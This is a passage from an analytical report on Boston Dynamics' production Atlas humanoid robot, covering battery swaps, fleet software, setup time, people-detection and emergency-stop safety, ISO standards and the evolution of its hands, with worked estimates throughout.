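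The time Atlas spends swapping batteries each day depends on whether a swap replaces one battery or both. Boston Dynamics writes that Atlas can swap "its own batteries" in less than three minutes, which suggests both, but the specification sheet refers to a single battery. If each swap replaces only one of the two and restores half the running time, the daily total rises to about 35 minutes in ordinary use and 69 minutes with heavy lifting. With heavy lifting, the robot would also need two spَares, because it would return every hour and a battery takes 90 minutes to charge.

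Walking to the station and back adds two minutes to each battery change if the station is 60 m away and the robot walks at one metre per second. If both batteries are replaced at once, the total lost time per day is then about 30 minutes in ordinary use and 58 with heavy lifting.

The batteries will also wear out. With one spare set, each set would charge about three times a day in ordinary use, or nearly 1,100 times a year. Lithium-ion cells commonly lose a fifth of their capacity after 500 to 1,000 full charges, and by then the robot would run for 3.2 hours on a charge instead of four. A factory might therefore have to replace the batteries every year, or more often if the robot does heavy lifting. Boston Dynamics gives neither a service life nor a price for the batteries.

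Gonzales (2026), in *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Robot Can Change Its Own Battery*, also reports a swap time of under three minutes, but cites the company's specifications rather than timing a swap. Whether swaps succeed reliably matters more than a few seconds' difference in speed. If one swap in a hundred failed, a fleet of 100 robots in ordinary use would have about six failures a day, and each might leave a robot idle until a person fixed the problem.

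### Operators, barcodes and factory software

Atlas can work autonomously or take commands from a person using a virtual-reality headset or a tablet. The headset is useful for recording demonstrations and for rescuing a robot that has made a mistake. Boston Dynamics calls the tablet control a "steering interface", which suggests that it is mainly for moving the robot around.

Remote help can make a fleet practical even if the robots are not fully autonomous. If each robot needed two minutes of help an hour, one operator could in theory look after 30. In practice the number would be smaller, because several robots might need help at once.

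To work without an operator, the robot must also identify the right parts to fetch. Two roof racks may look the same to a camera but belong on different car models. A barcode on the container can distinguish them if the scanner has a clear view of it. With RFID, a reader sends out a radio signal that powers a small tag, and the tag sends back an identification number. RFID does not need a clear view, but nearby metal can interfere with the signal, so steel racks and car parts may cause problems. Boston Dynamics lists both methods but does not specify where the scanner or reader is.

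The orders come from the plant's software. A manufacturing execution system (MES) records in real time which car is at which station, what parts it needs and which jobs are complete. A warehouse management system (WMS) tracks stock, including where each container is and how many parts remain in it. The MES can therefore identify which roof rack the next car needs, and the WMS can locate it.

Atlas connects to factory systems through Orbit, Boston Dynamics' software for managing its robots. Boston Dynamics' *Orbit* lists tools for scheduling jobs, viewing robots on a map, operating them remotely and summarizing their performance. Other programs can exchange data with Orbit through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can make to another. Orbit also supports webhooks, which are messages it sends automatically when a particular event occurs. A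 customer can run Orbit in the cloud or on computers at its own site. A plant might prefer to run it on site to keep production data private or to avoid depending on an internet connection.

Alberto Rodriguez told Koetsier that integration is a big cost when a factory adopts new technology, because the new system has to "speak the factory's language". The robot must receive commands and send back results. He pointed to the company's experience with Spot, where customers place inspection points around a site and the software decides which Spot to send to each one.

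That experience is relevant, but inspections are easier to schedule than production work. A thermal image of a pump is usually still useful if it arrives an hour late, whereas a late roof rack can stop a production line. The Orbit page mostly describes Spot's inspections. Boston Dynamics' product page for Atlas pictures Orbit with several Atlas robots, but the company has not published results from a plant where Orbit sends them production orders.

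### One part-sequencing order

Boston Dynamics has not published the messages that the systems exchange, so this example is hypothetical. The next three cars on a line need a black roof rack, a silver one and another black one.

The manufacturing execution system sends the sequence and a deadline to Orbit. Orbit looks up the racks' locations in the warehouse management system, which lists the black ones in container A and the silver ones in container B. One robot is closer, but its batteries are nearly empty, so Orbit assigns the job to another with three hours of charge left.

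The robot walks to the cart and scans its barcode to check that it has the right one. It scans container A, takes out a black rack and puts it in the first slot. It then fetches a silver rack from container B for the second slot and returns to container A for the third. After each placement it reports to Orbit, which signals the WMS to reduce the stock by one. When the cart is full, Orbit signals the MES that the cart is ready for the line.

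The reports back to the plant matter most when something changes. If container A has only one rack left, the WMS can order another container while the robot gets the silver rack. If a paint defect removes the second car from the sequence, the MES can send a new order before the cart leaves. Without the new order, the robot could follow its original instructions correctly and still deliver a silver rack to a car that needs a black one.

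The prototype did the physical part of this job in the October 2024 video, where it moved engine parts between containers and carts. SAN's *Atlas robot shows off full autonomy in latest Boston Dynamics demo* describes the location as a simulated industrial setting.

### Setting up a new application in less than a day

Boston Dynamics says a customer can adapt Atlas to its application "in less than a day", but does not specify what that adaptation includes. It could mean preparing the robot for an entirely new job or teaching a robot that already sequences parts to handle one more part.

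The first meaning is hard to reconcile with the company's history. Boston Dynamics' *atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid* describes the team as "laser-focused" on part sequencing in 2025, and the prototype did not try this work at Hyundai's plant until that autumn. For CES in January 2026, engineers spent several days training the prototype to place roof mouldings and still stood by to correct it. The company's product page lists preparation, evaluation, training and adoption as the four stages for customers, with training partly "on the job".

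IT Home's *Hyundai Plans to Deploy 25,000 Boston Dynamics Atlas Robots* (2026) reports that, well after the launch, trainers were still teleoperating Atlas at the RMAC, Hyundai's training and testing site, and that sequencing work at the Georgia plant would begin in 2028.

The robot could more plausibly learn a small change in a day, since operators can teach it by demonstration. If each attempt took two minutes, an operator could record 240 in eight hours, and a computer might train the network overnight. Boston Dynamics has not published how many demonstrations a typical new part requires.

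The factory would then have to test the result. To be 95% confident that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, the factory would need about 300 successes in a row, which takes five hours at one minute each. For 99.9%, it would need about 3,000, or 50 hours on one robot. Ten robots could finish in five hours, but a single failure would mean more testing. Connecting the plant's software could take even longer, although the factory would not have to repeat that work for every new part.

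Rodriguez was more cautious than the sales material, telling Koetsier that AI and control were still among the main bottlenecks in getting value from the hardware. He wants the robot to adapt when a factory changes a job, without "another few months of effort", and said the reasoning abilities this requires are an area of heavy investment. The available evidence supports quick setup as a goal, but no one has published measurements showing that Atlas can already do it.

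### Sharing a skill across the fleet

Boston Dynamics also says that once one Atlas learns a task, "that task can immediately be replicated" across the fleet. The copying itself is plausible, because a trained neural network is a computer file that any robot with compatible hardware can load.

However, a second robot may not perform the task as well. Its cameras may sit at a slightly different angle, its fingers may be more worn, or a technician may have recently replaced an arm. Another factory may have different lighting or racks. Training in varied conditions can make a network less sensitive to these differences. Boston Dynamics already does this for whole-body movement by simulating stiff joints and slippery floors, but that does not show that a grasp learned on one robot will work on a hundred.

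A convincing test would be to train one robot, copy the network to several others without further adjustment, and compare their success rates on the same parts. The comparison would then be repeated at a second site. Boston Dynamics has not published results of this kind.

Copying would still save a lot of work if each additional robot needed only a short check. If teaching a task took 40 hours and each check took one, preparing 100 robots would take 139 hours instead of 4,000. But copying can also spread a fault to every robot at once, so a careful operator would test a new skill on a few robots before sending it to the rest.

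## The body's shape, the head and safety around people

Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to work near people without a cage around it. Mario Bollini, who led the Atlas product team up to the launch and now directs human-robot interaction at the company, said in a webinar on 22 July that customers would choose a humanoid over other automation mainly for its flexibility (Boston Dynamics, 2026). They would lose that flexibility, he said, if they had to bolt cages to the floor and rearrange the workspace.

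Without a cage, people can come close enough to touch the robot. Someone also has to handle it while it is switched off, to move or repair it. Both situations influenced the body's shape.

### Gaps, offset joints and handles

A folding joint can crush a finger between the parts on either side of it. In the March webinar, the Boston Dynamics hardware team said it wanted a gap of at least 1 inch (25 mm) wherever a hand might get caught, and as much room as possible next to the hot cooling fins.

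ISO 13854, an international standard on crushing hazards in machinery, sets a minimum gap of 25 mm for a finger and 100 mm for a hand or fist. A 1-inch gap should therefore avoid crushing a finger, but it is too small to guarantee a hand's safety.

The gaps between the head and the shoulders and between the pelvis and the middle of the back made the robot larger. If each gap is 1 inch, together they add about 5 cm to its height.

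The team used offset links at the knees and elbows. Atlas's lower leg sits to one side of its upper leg, so the two can pass each other instead of pressing together as a person's calf and thigh do in a squat. This removes the pinch point behind the knee and lets the knee bend further. The forearm has a similar offset from the upper arm.

Offset links make the robot wider and strain its joints. If the lower leg is offset 8 cm to the side and the robot stands on that leg with 80 kg of its weight above the knee, the knee's bearings have to resist a sideways bending load of about 80 × 9.8 × 0.08 ≈ 63 newton-metres. A straight leg would avoid most of that load.

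The legs are the most obvious departure from a human body, and the team worried about them more than any other part. One member expected viewers to call the robot weird and was surprised when many said the shape made sense.

The team also put handles on the robot's back so that people can move it when it is off without putting their hands near a joint. The handles block part of the cameras' view. A handle 3 cm wide and 15 cm from a camera would hide a strip 40 cm wide 2 m away, almost enough to conceal a person. James Cuseo, who leads the computing and sensing team, says in Vision Systems Design's *Inside Atlas* (2026) that the designers first tried for "no compromises", but that people handling an unpowered robot need "something safe to grab on".

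The company plans to address these blind spots in software, since the robot can turn its head or move to see past the handles. Someone walking by would cross the narrow strip in well under a second, so a person standing still behind the robot is the greater worry.

### Whether a factory robot needs legs or a human outline

Aaron Abroff, the head of industrial design, said in March that the company was "targeting a humanoid capability, but we're not targeting a humanoid form". Boston Dynamics had already argued when it introduced the prototype in 2024 that a human form suits a world designed for people but need not limit how a robot moves. Playter said at CES that there was "more to it than just copying nature", according to Futurism.

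Outside the company, people disagree about whether such a robot needs legs. Brian Heater, managing editor at the Association for Advancing Automation, suggested to Aya Durbin, the director of product for Atlas, that a company seeking a quick return would use wheels. Durbin replied that her answer might be different at another company. She said Boston Dynamics had worked on mobility for 30 years, so it could give Atlas legs and still concentrate on handling objects, which she considers the harder problem. This reasoning does not explain why a factory would buy a robot with legs instead of wheels.

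Rough ground is a weak reason too, according to *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?*, because companies can design industrial buildings to suit their machines. Amazon, for example, developed ways to make warehouse floors flatter for its wheeled robots. But Alberto Rodriguez, the director of robot behavior, told Koetsier that factories are often less flat than they look. A robot may have to cross the gap between a loading dock and a trailer, or climb stairs to a mezzanine. His argument applies best to existing buildings, where altering the floor would be expensive.

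According to the blog post and Rodriguez, legs save space because a wheeled robot needs a base wide enough for any direction in which it might reach. Suppose a 90 kg wheeled robot holds a 30 kg part 0.9 m from its centre, with 14 kg of its own weight in its outstretched arms. The combined centre of mass is then about 28 cm off centre, so the base must extend at least that far. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, with the centre of mass 1.1 m above the floor, adds another 22 cm, so the base would need to be about 1 m across. A heavy battery near the floor would allow a narrower base but add weight. A two-legged robot can put one foot forward and lean back while staying narrow from side to side.

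Koetsier also repeated a view he had heard at Apptronik, a competing humanoid maker, that wheels can do most of the job but legs have "a higher ceiling". Boston Dynamics has not published a comparison of Atlas with a wheeled robot doing the same work, so a buyer cannot yet tell how much the saved space is worth.

A legged robot need not look like a person. *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* contrasts Atlas with the Figure 03 and 1X NEO robots, whose makers copy human proportions closely. Human proportions make a robot easier to teleoperate and let it use human tools and learn from the huge amount of existing video of people. They may also make it seem more pleasant to work beside.

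The blog's author finds most of these arguments weak. The author argues that tools will change as robots become common, so a warehouse will buy self-driving forklifts and won't need a humanoid to drive one. On learning from video, the post cites research by Physical Intelligence, a company that trained neural networks on data from both people and robots. The networks learned to represent the same task in a similar way for both, even though the robots were simple arms with two-finger grippers. However, those tasks required little dexterity, so the result may not apply to harder ones.

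Teleoperation is a more serious difficulty for Atlas because an operator cannot turn 180 degrees at the waist, so demonstrations alone will not teach the robot to use its most unusual joints. The blog suggests starting from human demonstrations and improving on them with reinforcement learning, which can produce movements no person could perform.

A human outline may also make Atlas safer to work near, because people know roughly how far another person can reach and how quickly they can turn round. However, Atlas can turn its upper body to face backward without moving its feet, so a worker who judged it by human standards could stand too close.

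In Boston Dynamics' July webinar, Leland Hepler, a product designer and former Disney animator, argued that people feel safe around a robot when they can predict its movements. He had watched Spot walk many times, but still felt uneasy when lab experiments made it move erratically, even though he knew it could hardly hurt him.

Bollini thinks Atlas's strange shape helps, because a robot with human proportions that moved in the same way would disturb people for longer, but he cited no study. Hepler offered some evidence that people get used to strange robots. When the video of the electric prototype standing up horrified viewers, he read his colleagues similar comments, then revealed that people had written them six years earlier about Spot opening a door. However, a worker who is used to a robot can't necessarily predict its movements, and may stand too close because they have stopped worrying.

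### A head without a face

Boston Dynamics argued internally about whether the electric Atlas should have a head. Bollini said that the neck has two degrees of freedom, both of which can fail, and that the company would probably have left the head out if it had cared only about cost and reliability. It kept the head partly to show people what the robot is attending to. The head is also a good place for cameras because the body blocks less of their view.

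In an August interview with Boston Dynamics, the mechanical engineer Taylor Frey-Baker said that the head contains four perception modules, each with two camera sensors. Like a pair of eyes, the two sensors see an object from slightly different positions. The closer the object is, the more its position differs between the two images. Its distance is

distance = focal length × spacing between the sensors ÷ shift between the images

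where the focal length and the shift are both in pixels. Suppose each module covers a quarter of a circle with an image 1,600 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of 800 pixels, and its sensors are 8 cm apart. A person 2 m away then appears 800 × 0.08 ÷ 2 = 32 pixels further to one side in one image than in the other. If the computer misjudges this shift by half a pixel, its estimate of the distance will be off by about 3 cm. At 5 m the same mistake causes an error of about 20 cm, because the error grows with the square of the distance. Boston Dynamics has not published the cameras' resolution or spacing.

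The Boston Dynamics specification sheet lists a "360° camera view". The hardware team explained that people accept it when a worker backs into something, but consider the same mistake "almost unacceptable" in a robot because technology should be able to prevent it.

Atlas has a neck joint that lets it see its feet and high shelves. The joint began as a way to nod, by about 10 degrees, to someone who came in or gave it a command. The team now uses the upward tilt more. A small downward tilt lets the robot see floor much closer to its feet. If a camera 1.8 m above the floor could see down to 60 degrees below horizontal, the nearest visible floor would be about 1 m away. Tilting the head down by 10 degrees would reduce that distance to about 0.66 m, close to where the next step might land.

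The front of the head has a thick silicone ring that lights up and serves as padding. The head also has a light ring at the back and a light on a short antenna post. Abroff likes the front ring because it works as a face "without becoming too literal". The prototype's head had no eyes either. IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics Highlights AI Powered Robot Safety at AI Summit London* reports that Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president of policy and government relations, said the company chose a circle to counter fears inspired by science fiction.

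The designers are still working out what the lights should mean. For factory use, Bollini wants a blinking light and a clear error message when there is a problem. Hepler suggested a dot that circles the ring, as on a loading screen, to show that the robot has paused to process something and is not broken. An occasional blink could show that it is still operating.

The direction of the head is another signal. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so a worker who sees the head turn towards a part can guess where the hand will go next. Cameras at the back of its head let Atlas detect someone behind it without turning, but Bollini said it would probably turn its head anyway so that the person knows it has seen them.

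A light on the head comes on when the robot is recording data to train its handling of objects. The cameras stay on even when the light is off, because Atlas always needs them to detect people. Bollini promised that Atlas would not use its cameras for surveillance, but workers have to trust the company and their employer about what happens to the images.

### A desktop computer that has to survive a fall

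Cuseo called the head "a computer on a neck". He had worked on more than 30 personal computers at Apple and found this one by far the most challenging. The head needs the performance of a powerful desktop and the toughness of a mobile device, and it must be waterproof to meet the robot's IP67 rating.

Waterproofing makes cooling harder. The head has a fan, but it cannot blow outside air over the circuit boards without letting in dust and water. The fan probably moves air over sealed metal fins or circulates the air inside the head.

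One of the team said that robots "fall all the time" in the laboratory and that it would be a disaster if the head broke every time. Cuseo wants the head to survive if the robot trips, falls from a height of 2 m and hits the edge of a table. The average deceleration in such a fall, in multiples of gravity, is roughly the height of the drop divided by the stopping distance. If the silicone ring hits the table and squashes by 2 cm, the average is about 100 times gravity. If a hard part of the shell hits it and gives by only 2 mm, the average is about 1,000 times gravity.

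In March 2026, Cuseo called this the fifth version of Boston Dynamics' humanoid head and said there would "certainly be 6 and 7 before we ship this product". Two months earlier, the company had announced that production would begin immediately and that robots would go to Hyundai and Google DeepMind in 2026. Cuseo presumably meant shipping to ordinary customers, in which case the first robots have a head that the company already expected to replace.

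The computer in Atlas's head should be easy to replace. Frey-Baker said that the whole head comes off and that the computer slides in and out of it like a video game cartridge. Bollini expects Atlas to run continuously for at least three years, during which much better computers will probably appear. A customer could then upgrade the computer without buying a new robot.

Boston Dynamics has confirmed that the electric Atlas uses an Nvidia computer, but has not confirmed this for the production version specifically. Its March press release, *Atlas leads the humanoid industry by designing in NVIDIA Jetson Thor* (2025), is about the prototype, the robot the company had at the time. Jetson Thor is a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots. In August, Nvidia (2025) named Boston Dynamics as an early adopter of it.

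On the day of the launch, Nvidia (2026) listed Boston Dynamics among companies showing new robots built on its technology. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots* reports that Boston Dynamics had put Thor in its existing humanoid. The product version very likely uses Thor or something similar, but neither announcement specifies which computer it has.

Nvidia claims that Thor has 7.5 times the AI computing power of its predecessor, Jetson Orin, and 3.5 times the energy efficiency. These figures imply that Thor uses about twice as much power at full load (7.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.1). Nvidia rates it at up to 130 watts. If Atlas carries only 70 battery cells and so averages about 325 watts in ordinary work, a Thor at full load would account for 40% of that, and nearly all of its power would become heat inside the sealed head.

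### Detecting people without a fence

The specification sheet lists "human detection" and "fenceless guarding" under the robot's safety system but explains neither. Bollini said in July that the plan is for Atlas to work normally as long as people stay at least 2 m away. If someone comes closer, it will turn its head towards them, blink its light and probably pause. If they come within 1 m, it will start to make itself safe. Depending on the task and the person's distance, it might stand still, put down what it is holding or slowly lower itself.

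Whether 2 m is enough depends on how quickly the robot can react. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If Atlas took 0.2 seconds to detect someone and another 0.5 seconds to stop a hand moving towards them at 1 metre per second, the person would cover 1.12 m in that time. The hand would travel 0.2 m before braking and about 0.25 m while braking. With 0.1 m added for measurement error, the total is about 1.7 m, so a 2 m boundary would be just enough.

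If the hand moves at 2 metres per second and takes a second to stop, the total rises to about 3.4 m, and Atlas would need a larger boundary or a lower speed. Bollini did not say whether the company measures the 2 m from the robot's body or its outstretched hand, which could change the margin by most of a metre.

A person walking steadily would cross from the 2 m boundary to the 1 m boundary in about 0.6 seconds. That may be long enough for the robot to stop moving, but not to crouch or to put down a 30 kg part.

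Pausing also reduces working time. If people came within 2 m of a robot 20 times an hour and each interruption lasted 15 seconds, the robot would lose two hours a day, while battery swaps take about 18 minutes. Interruptions might be much rarer in a parts warehouse with marked walkways. On an assembly line where people work side by side, a robot with a 2 m boundary could hardly work at all, so Hyundai's plan to use Atlas in general assembly depends on shrinking the boundary. Bollini called the present distance deliberately conservative and said the robot already had the hardware to work closer to people.

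Boston Dynamics wants a detection system it can certify, which requires giving an independent assessor enough evidence that the system very rarely fails. Robot safety functions often have to meet Performance Level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a camera system detected 99.9% of the people who approached, and 20 approached each hour, it would miss someone about once every 50 hours.

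The comparison is rough, because Performance Level d mainly concerns faults in the control system, and a camera system has many images in which to detect the same person. But those chances are not independent, since someone crouching behind a cart may be hidden in every image.

Bollini said that everything Atlas needs to stay safe and control its body should run on board, without relying on a network. If the robot loses Wi-Fi, it may not be able to start its next task, but it should still be able to walk to its dock and report the problem through a wired connection.

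### Stopping a robot that can fall

People also need a way to stop the robot when its software goes wrong. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, an emergency stop can cut power to the motors while brakes hold the joints. Atlas needs power to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall.

Even with brakes on every joint, Atlas would topple as one rigid piece if they locked mid-step. A rigid, uniform body 1.9 m tall that starts 5 degrees from vertical takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor, and its top lands at about 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). Without brakes, the joints would give way and the robot would crumple closer to its feet, but people nearby would have even less time to move.

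A robot that fell over at full length would reach about 1.9 m from its feet, just inside the 2 m boundary. Bollini did not give this as the reason for choosing 2 m, and an outstretched arm or a long car part could reach further.

A controlled stop is safer in most cases. The robot keeps its power for a few seconds while it puts down its load and kneels or crouches, then switches off its motors. But someone may be pressing the stop button because the balance software or a joint sensor has failed, and a controlled stop depends on both. A separate safety controller could set a time limit and cut the power if the robot was not down by then, though the robot might still fall.

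Bollini said that Atlas will have an emergency stop button on its back, with others on the handheld controller and in Orbit, the company's fleet software. He did not specify whether the buttons will cut the power at once or make the robot lower itself first. Anyone pressing the button on the back has to come within arm's reach of a robot that may be moving unpredictably, so the remote buttons could be more useful in an emergency.

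The company is also testing spoken commands and gestures, such as raising a hand or crossing the arms. Bollini does not want customers to rely on these for safety unless the company can certify them, and it is very hard to guarantee that a robot will hear someone shouting "stop" in a loud factory.

A wheeled robot with a wide enough base can brake and cut its power without falling over. A legged robot can fall when its power is cut, so a factory that chooses legs to save floor space may have to keep some of that space clear as a safety zone.

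### Standards and certification

No published international standard fully covers a robot like Atlas. Experts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained what each existing standard leaves out when they proposed a new one.

| Standard | What it covers | Why it is not enough for Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Does not address the risks of a robot that moves around |
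| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that must balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as personal care robots | Does not address industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Still a draft |

ISO 10218 is still relevant to Atlas's arms. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, the standard's 2025 edition absorbed an earlier specification on robots that share a workspace with people, which set limits on the force and pressure of a collision. Those limits help engineers design an arm that bumps into people gently, but they don't help much with the danger of a 90 kg robot falling on someone.

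The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, the start of a committee's consultation on the draft, which still needs a wider vote and final approval before publication. An earlier working draft completed its comment stage in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. A European version is also under way, and *prEN ISO 25785-1*, from the German standards institute, DIN, dates the project's start to January 2026.

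Humanoid Liability gives 2027 as the standard's expected publication date. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a components maker that belongs to the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and describes a three-year schedule, which would end in mid-2028. Boston Dynamics plans its customer pilots for 2028, so the first could begin before the standard is ready.

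The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it might not cover Atlas while someone steers it with a tablet. It does not address the hazards of freezers or extreme climates, although Boston Dynamics lists Atlas as able to operate down to −20 °C. ISO plans a separate second part on how a factory integrates such robots into its work, so passing the first part would not show that a particular workstation was safe.

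Specialists outside the company also consider the current standards inadequate. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Aaron Prather argues that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook the risk of a robot losing its balance. Sárosi's 2025 review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

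Koetsier reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (October 2026) that humanoids could leave their cages within 18 months but that the standards were far from ready. He warned that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, not how it handles rare, confusing situations. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told him that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems to learn from such cases. iMerit has an interest in that conclusion because it sells data services to AI developers, and Cass's main example was a cluttered home with children and pets, which is much harder to predict than a factory. Still, Koetsier's point about demonstrations applies to Atlas, since most of the public evidence about it comes from videos and shows.

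Boston Dynamics has not published any safety certification for Atlas. The specification sheet and launch announcement list safety features but no certificate, and in July 2026 Bollini still described certification as a goal.

Boston Dynamics said in its 2025 press release about Thor that it was working with Nvidia on the design of safety and security systems. In June, Nvidia (2026) announced a safety platform for robots, including a laboratory that helps companies prepare for certification by others. The laboratory is also accredited to carry out safety inspections. An Nvidia blog post names Boston Dynamics in connection with the laboratory but does not report that Atlas has passed an inspection.

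A factory that assesses the risks itself can use a robot before a dedicated standard exists. Bollini noted that a customer's safety team is liable for the machines it allows on site. For Atlas, that team would need to know how often the robot fails to detect a person, how far it travels before it stops, and what happens when someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is mid-step. Boston Dynamics has not published any of this information.

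## The hands, from three digits to the design of October 2026

Nearly half of the product version's 56 degrees of freedom are probably in its hands. Boston Dynamics has built two-, three- and four-digit hands for Atlas, counting the thumb.

### Why a factory hand is hard to build

A factory hand has to hold both heavy and fragile objects. When a finger and thumb squeeze an object from opposite sides, friction holds it up. The squeeze each must apply is

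squeeze = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

A rubbery fingertip on a dry part plausibly has a friction coefficient of 0.5. At that value, a 20 kg part, the robot's one-handed limit, needs a squeeze of 196 newtons, equal to its weight. If oil cuts the coefficient to 0.15, the squeeze rises to about 650 newtons. An empty 10 g paper cup needs only 0.1 newtons at a coefficient of 0.5, and may crumple under a few newtons. A hand that handles both the cup and the dry part has to control forces over a range of about 2,000 to 1.

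Heavy parts are easier to hold if the fingers can hook underneath them, because the grip then depends less on friction. But a part may have no edge to hook, or may sit too close to other parts for fingers to fit around it.

The motors, gears and sensors also have to fit in very little space. Boston Dynamics calls this "a very hard design problem" (quoted in Dorn, *How the Gripper 'Hand' on the Boston Dynamics Atlas Humanoid Robot Has Evolved Over Time*). In people, much of the gripping force comes from forearm muscles, which pull on the fingers through tendons. Some robot hands copy this with motors in the forearm and thin cables, which keeps the fingers slim, but the cables stretch and wear. Putting the motors in the finger joints avoids the cables but makes the fingers thicker.

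The hand must also survive hitting shelves and having the 90 kg robot fall on it. Karl Price, a gripper engineer, discusses this in Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*. He admires the human hand's dexterity, sense of touch, slimness and force for its size, and says the challenge is matching them all at once.

Alberto Rodriguez, the director of robot behavior, told IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. According to the magazine's article, excerpted by Dave Lee (2026) in *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, a hand with everything packed into a human shape will be very fragile, very expensive or both, and for now such hands are good only for research and demonstrations.

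### The prototype's three digits

The first gripper in this line, GR1, had two fingers and suited light lifting, according to Dorn. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that GR1 worked much of the time but tended to fail with extended use. The company added a thumb to its successor, GR2, and designed it to be more rugged.

Kuindersma told CBS News that one of the three digits on the prototype's hand can swing round to act as a thumb. It can then pinch small objects against one finger, or the digits can spread wide to grasp large ones.

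The hand has seven motors, two in each digit and one more that swings the thumb. RoboHorizon's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Got New Hands and We Have So Many Questions* (2026) adds that the fingers can bend backward and that the thumb can swing across the whole palm.

A pinch is precise but weak because the object is at the far end of the finger. If the joint at the base of a finger produces 3 newton-metres of torque, it can push with 30 newtons at a fingertip 10 cm away. In a wide grasp, the same joint can push with 75 newtons on an object 4 cm away, and the palm can help support the object.

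Tactile sensors in the fingertips feed the neural network that controls the robot, so it can learn how hard to squeeze. Popular Science reports that the aim is to use as little force as possible. This protects fragile parts and keeps the motors cool. But if the network copies an operator who grips too tightly in the training data, it will learn to squeeze too hard.

Touch can also reveal a slipping part sooner than an ordinary camera can. An object that comes completely loose falls about 5 mm in the 33 milliseconds between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. A pressure sensor read 1,000 times a second could detect the change almost at once, although the fingers would still need time to tighten. Boston Dynamics has not published how often its sensors take readings.

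The three-digit hands also have cameras in their palms, which can still see a part when a closing hand blocks the view from the head. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, the hand can do much of what a five-fingered robot hand can, which is plausible for picking up roof racks but less so for using tools.

Three digits limit the robot when it has to adjust an object without putting it down. An object held between two small, hard fingertips can spin about the line joining them. A third fingertip away from that line stops the spin if there is enough friction. A three-digit hand therefore needs all its digits for a secure fingertip grip, and lifting one to reposition it loosens the grip. Soft fingertips and the palm help, but a fourth digit lets three hold the object while one moves.

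### Three fingers or four on the product version

Reports of the January launch described the product version as having a four-fingered hand. Boston Dynamics lists "tactile fingers and palm" among the robot's sensors, so its touch sensing extends beyond the fingertips.

Some articles describe three fingers instead. RoboHorizon called the product version's hand "three-fingered", but also completely different from the gripper the company had presented three months earlier. The writer may not have counted the thumb. The hand the company showed in October 2026 has three fingers and a thumb, and IEEE Spectrum calls it a four-finger hand.

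SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade* also describes Atlas "in its most recent form" as having only three fingers. It draws on the *60 Minutes* broadcast, which showed the prototype, so the number is right for the prototype but not for the product version.

The specification sheet offers indirect evidence that the product version did not use the prototype's hands. Two hands with seven degrees of freedom each would account for 14 of the robot's 56, leaving 42 for the rest of the body, far too many for a robot whose designers recalled only 23 main actuators. The January hand must have had many more joints than the prototype's.

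### The hand shown in October 2026

Boston Dynamics released a video of a new four-digit hand on 1 October 2026. An accompanying article on its blog, *Robot Hands for Modern AI and Real Work*, argues that a useful humanoid hand requires much more than theoretical capability.

The hand has 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each finger, according to Kim Dong-ho's *Drilling Holes and Tightening Nuts* (2026) in the Korean newspaper Financial News. With only two joints, a fingertip can reach only points on a single surface, but three suitably arranged joints let it move in any direction within its reach. The thumb's fourth joint also gives it some choice of the angle at which its tip approaches a point.

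N+1's *The Atlas Robot Was Left Without a Little Finger* (2026) reports that the hand is slightly larger than an average human hand and that its fingers spread much further apart. Kim writes that Boston Dynamics kept it close to human size so that Atlas could use existing tools. The similar size should also make it easier for operators to guide the robot's fingers with their own, although the robot has no little finger.

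#### Thirteen identical motors

The actuators are replaceable modules built into the joints. Gubailovsky (2026), in *Boston Dynamics Shows a New Design for a Humanoid Robot's Hand*, reports that all 13 are identical and that no fragile cables run through the joints. It is unclear how power and data reach the fingertips without such cables. They could travel through a flexible printed circuit or through sliding contacts like those in the company's slip-ring patent.

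As in the body, sharing one actuator design simplifies spares and testing, but finger joints need different amounts of torque. Suppose a finger's three joints are 10, 6 and 3 cm from its tip, and the tip pushes with 20 newtons. The joints then need 2, 1.2 and 0.6 newton-metres of torque. An actuator strong enough for the base joint is more than three times as strong as the last joint needs, and its extra weight there is near the fingertip, where it slows the finger most.

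#### Leaving out the little finger

Rodriguez said the team used simulations and 3D-printed models to consider questions ranging from how many thumbs the hand should have to whether it needed a little finger. Team members also spent a day with their little fingers fastened to their ring fingers to find out what they could no longer do. They concluded that a fifth digit did not justify adding three more actuators, according to N+1.

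The experiment was informal, and its subjects already had excellent control of their other fingers. But it addressed the right question, because every extra joint is another part that can fail. If each actuator had a 1% chance of failing in a month, a robot with 26 of them in its hands would have a 23% chance of at least one hand failure. Adding two little fingers would raise the total to 32 and the chance to about 28%. The old three-digit hands, with 14 actuators, would have a 13% chance. The company accepted a higher risk of failure to gain dexterity but stopped at four digits. Kim also lists power consumption and the cost of parts among its reasons.

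#### Touch, strength and durability

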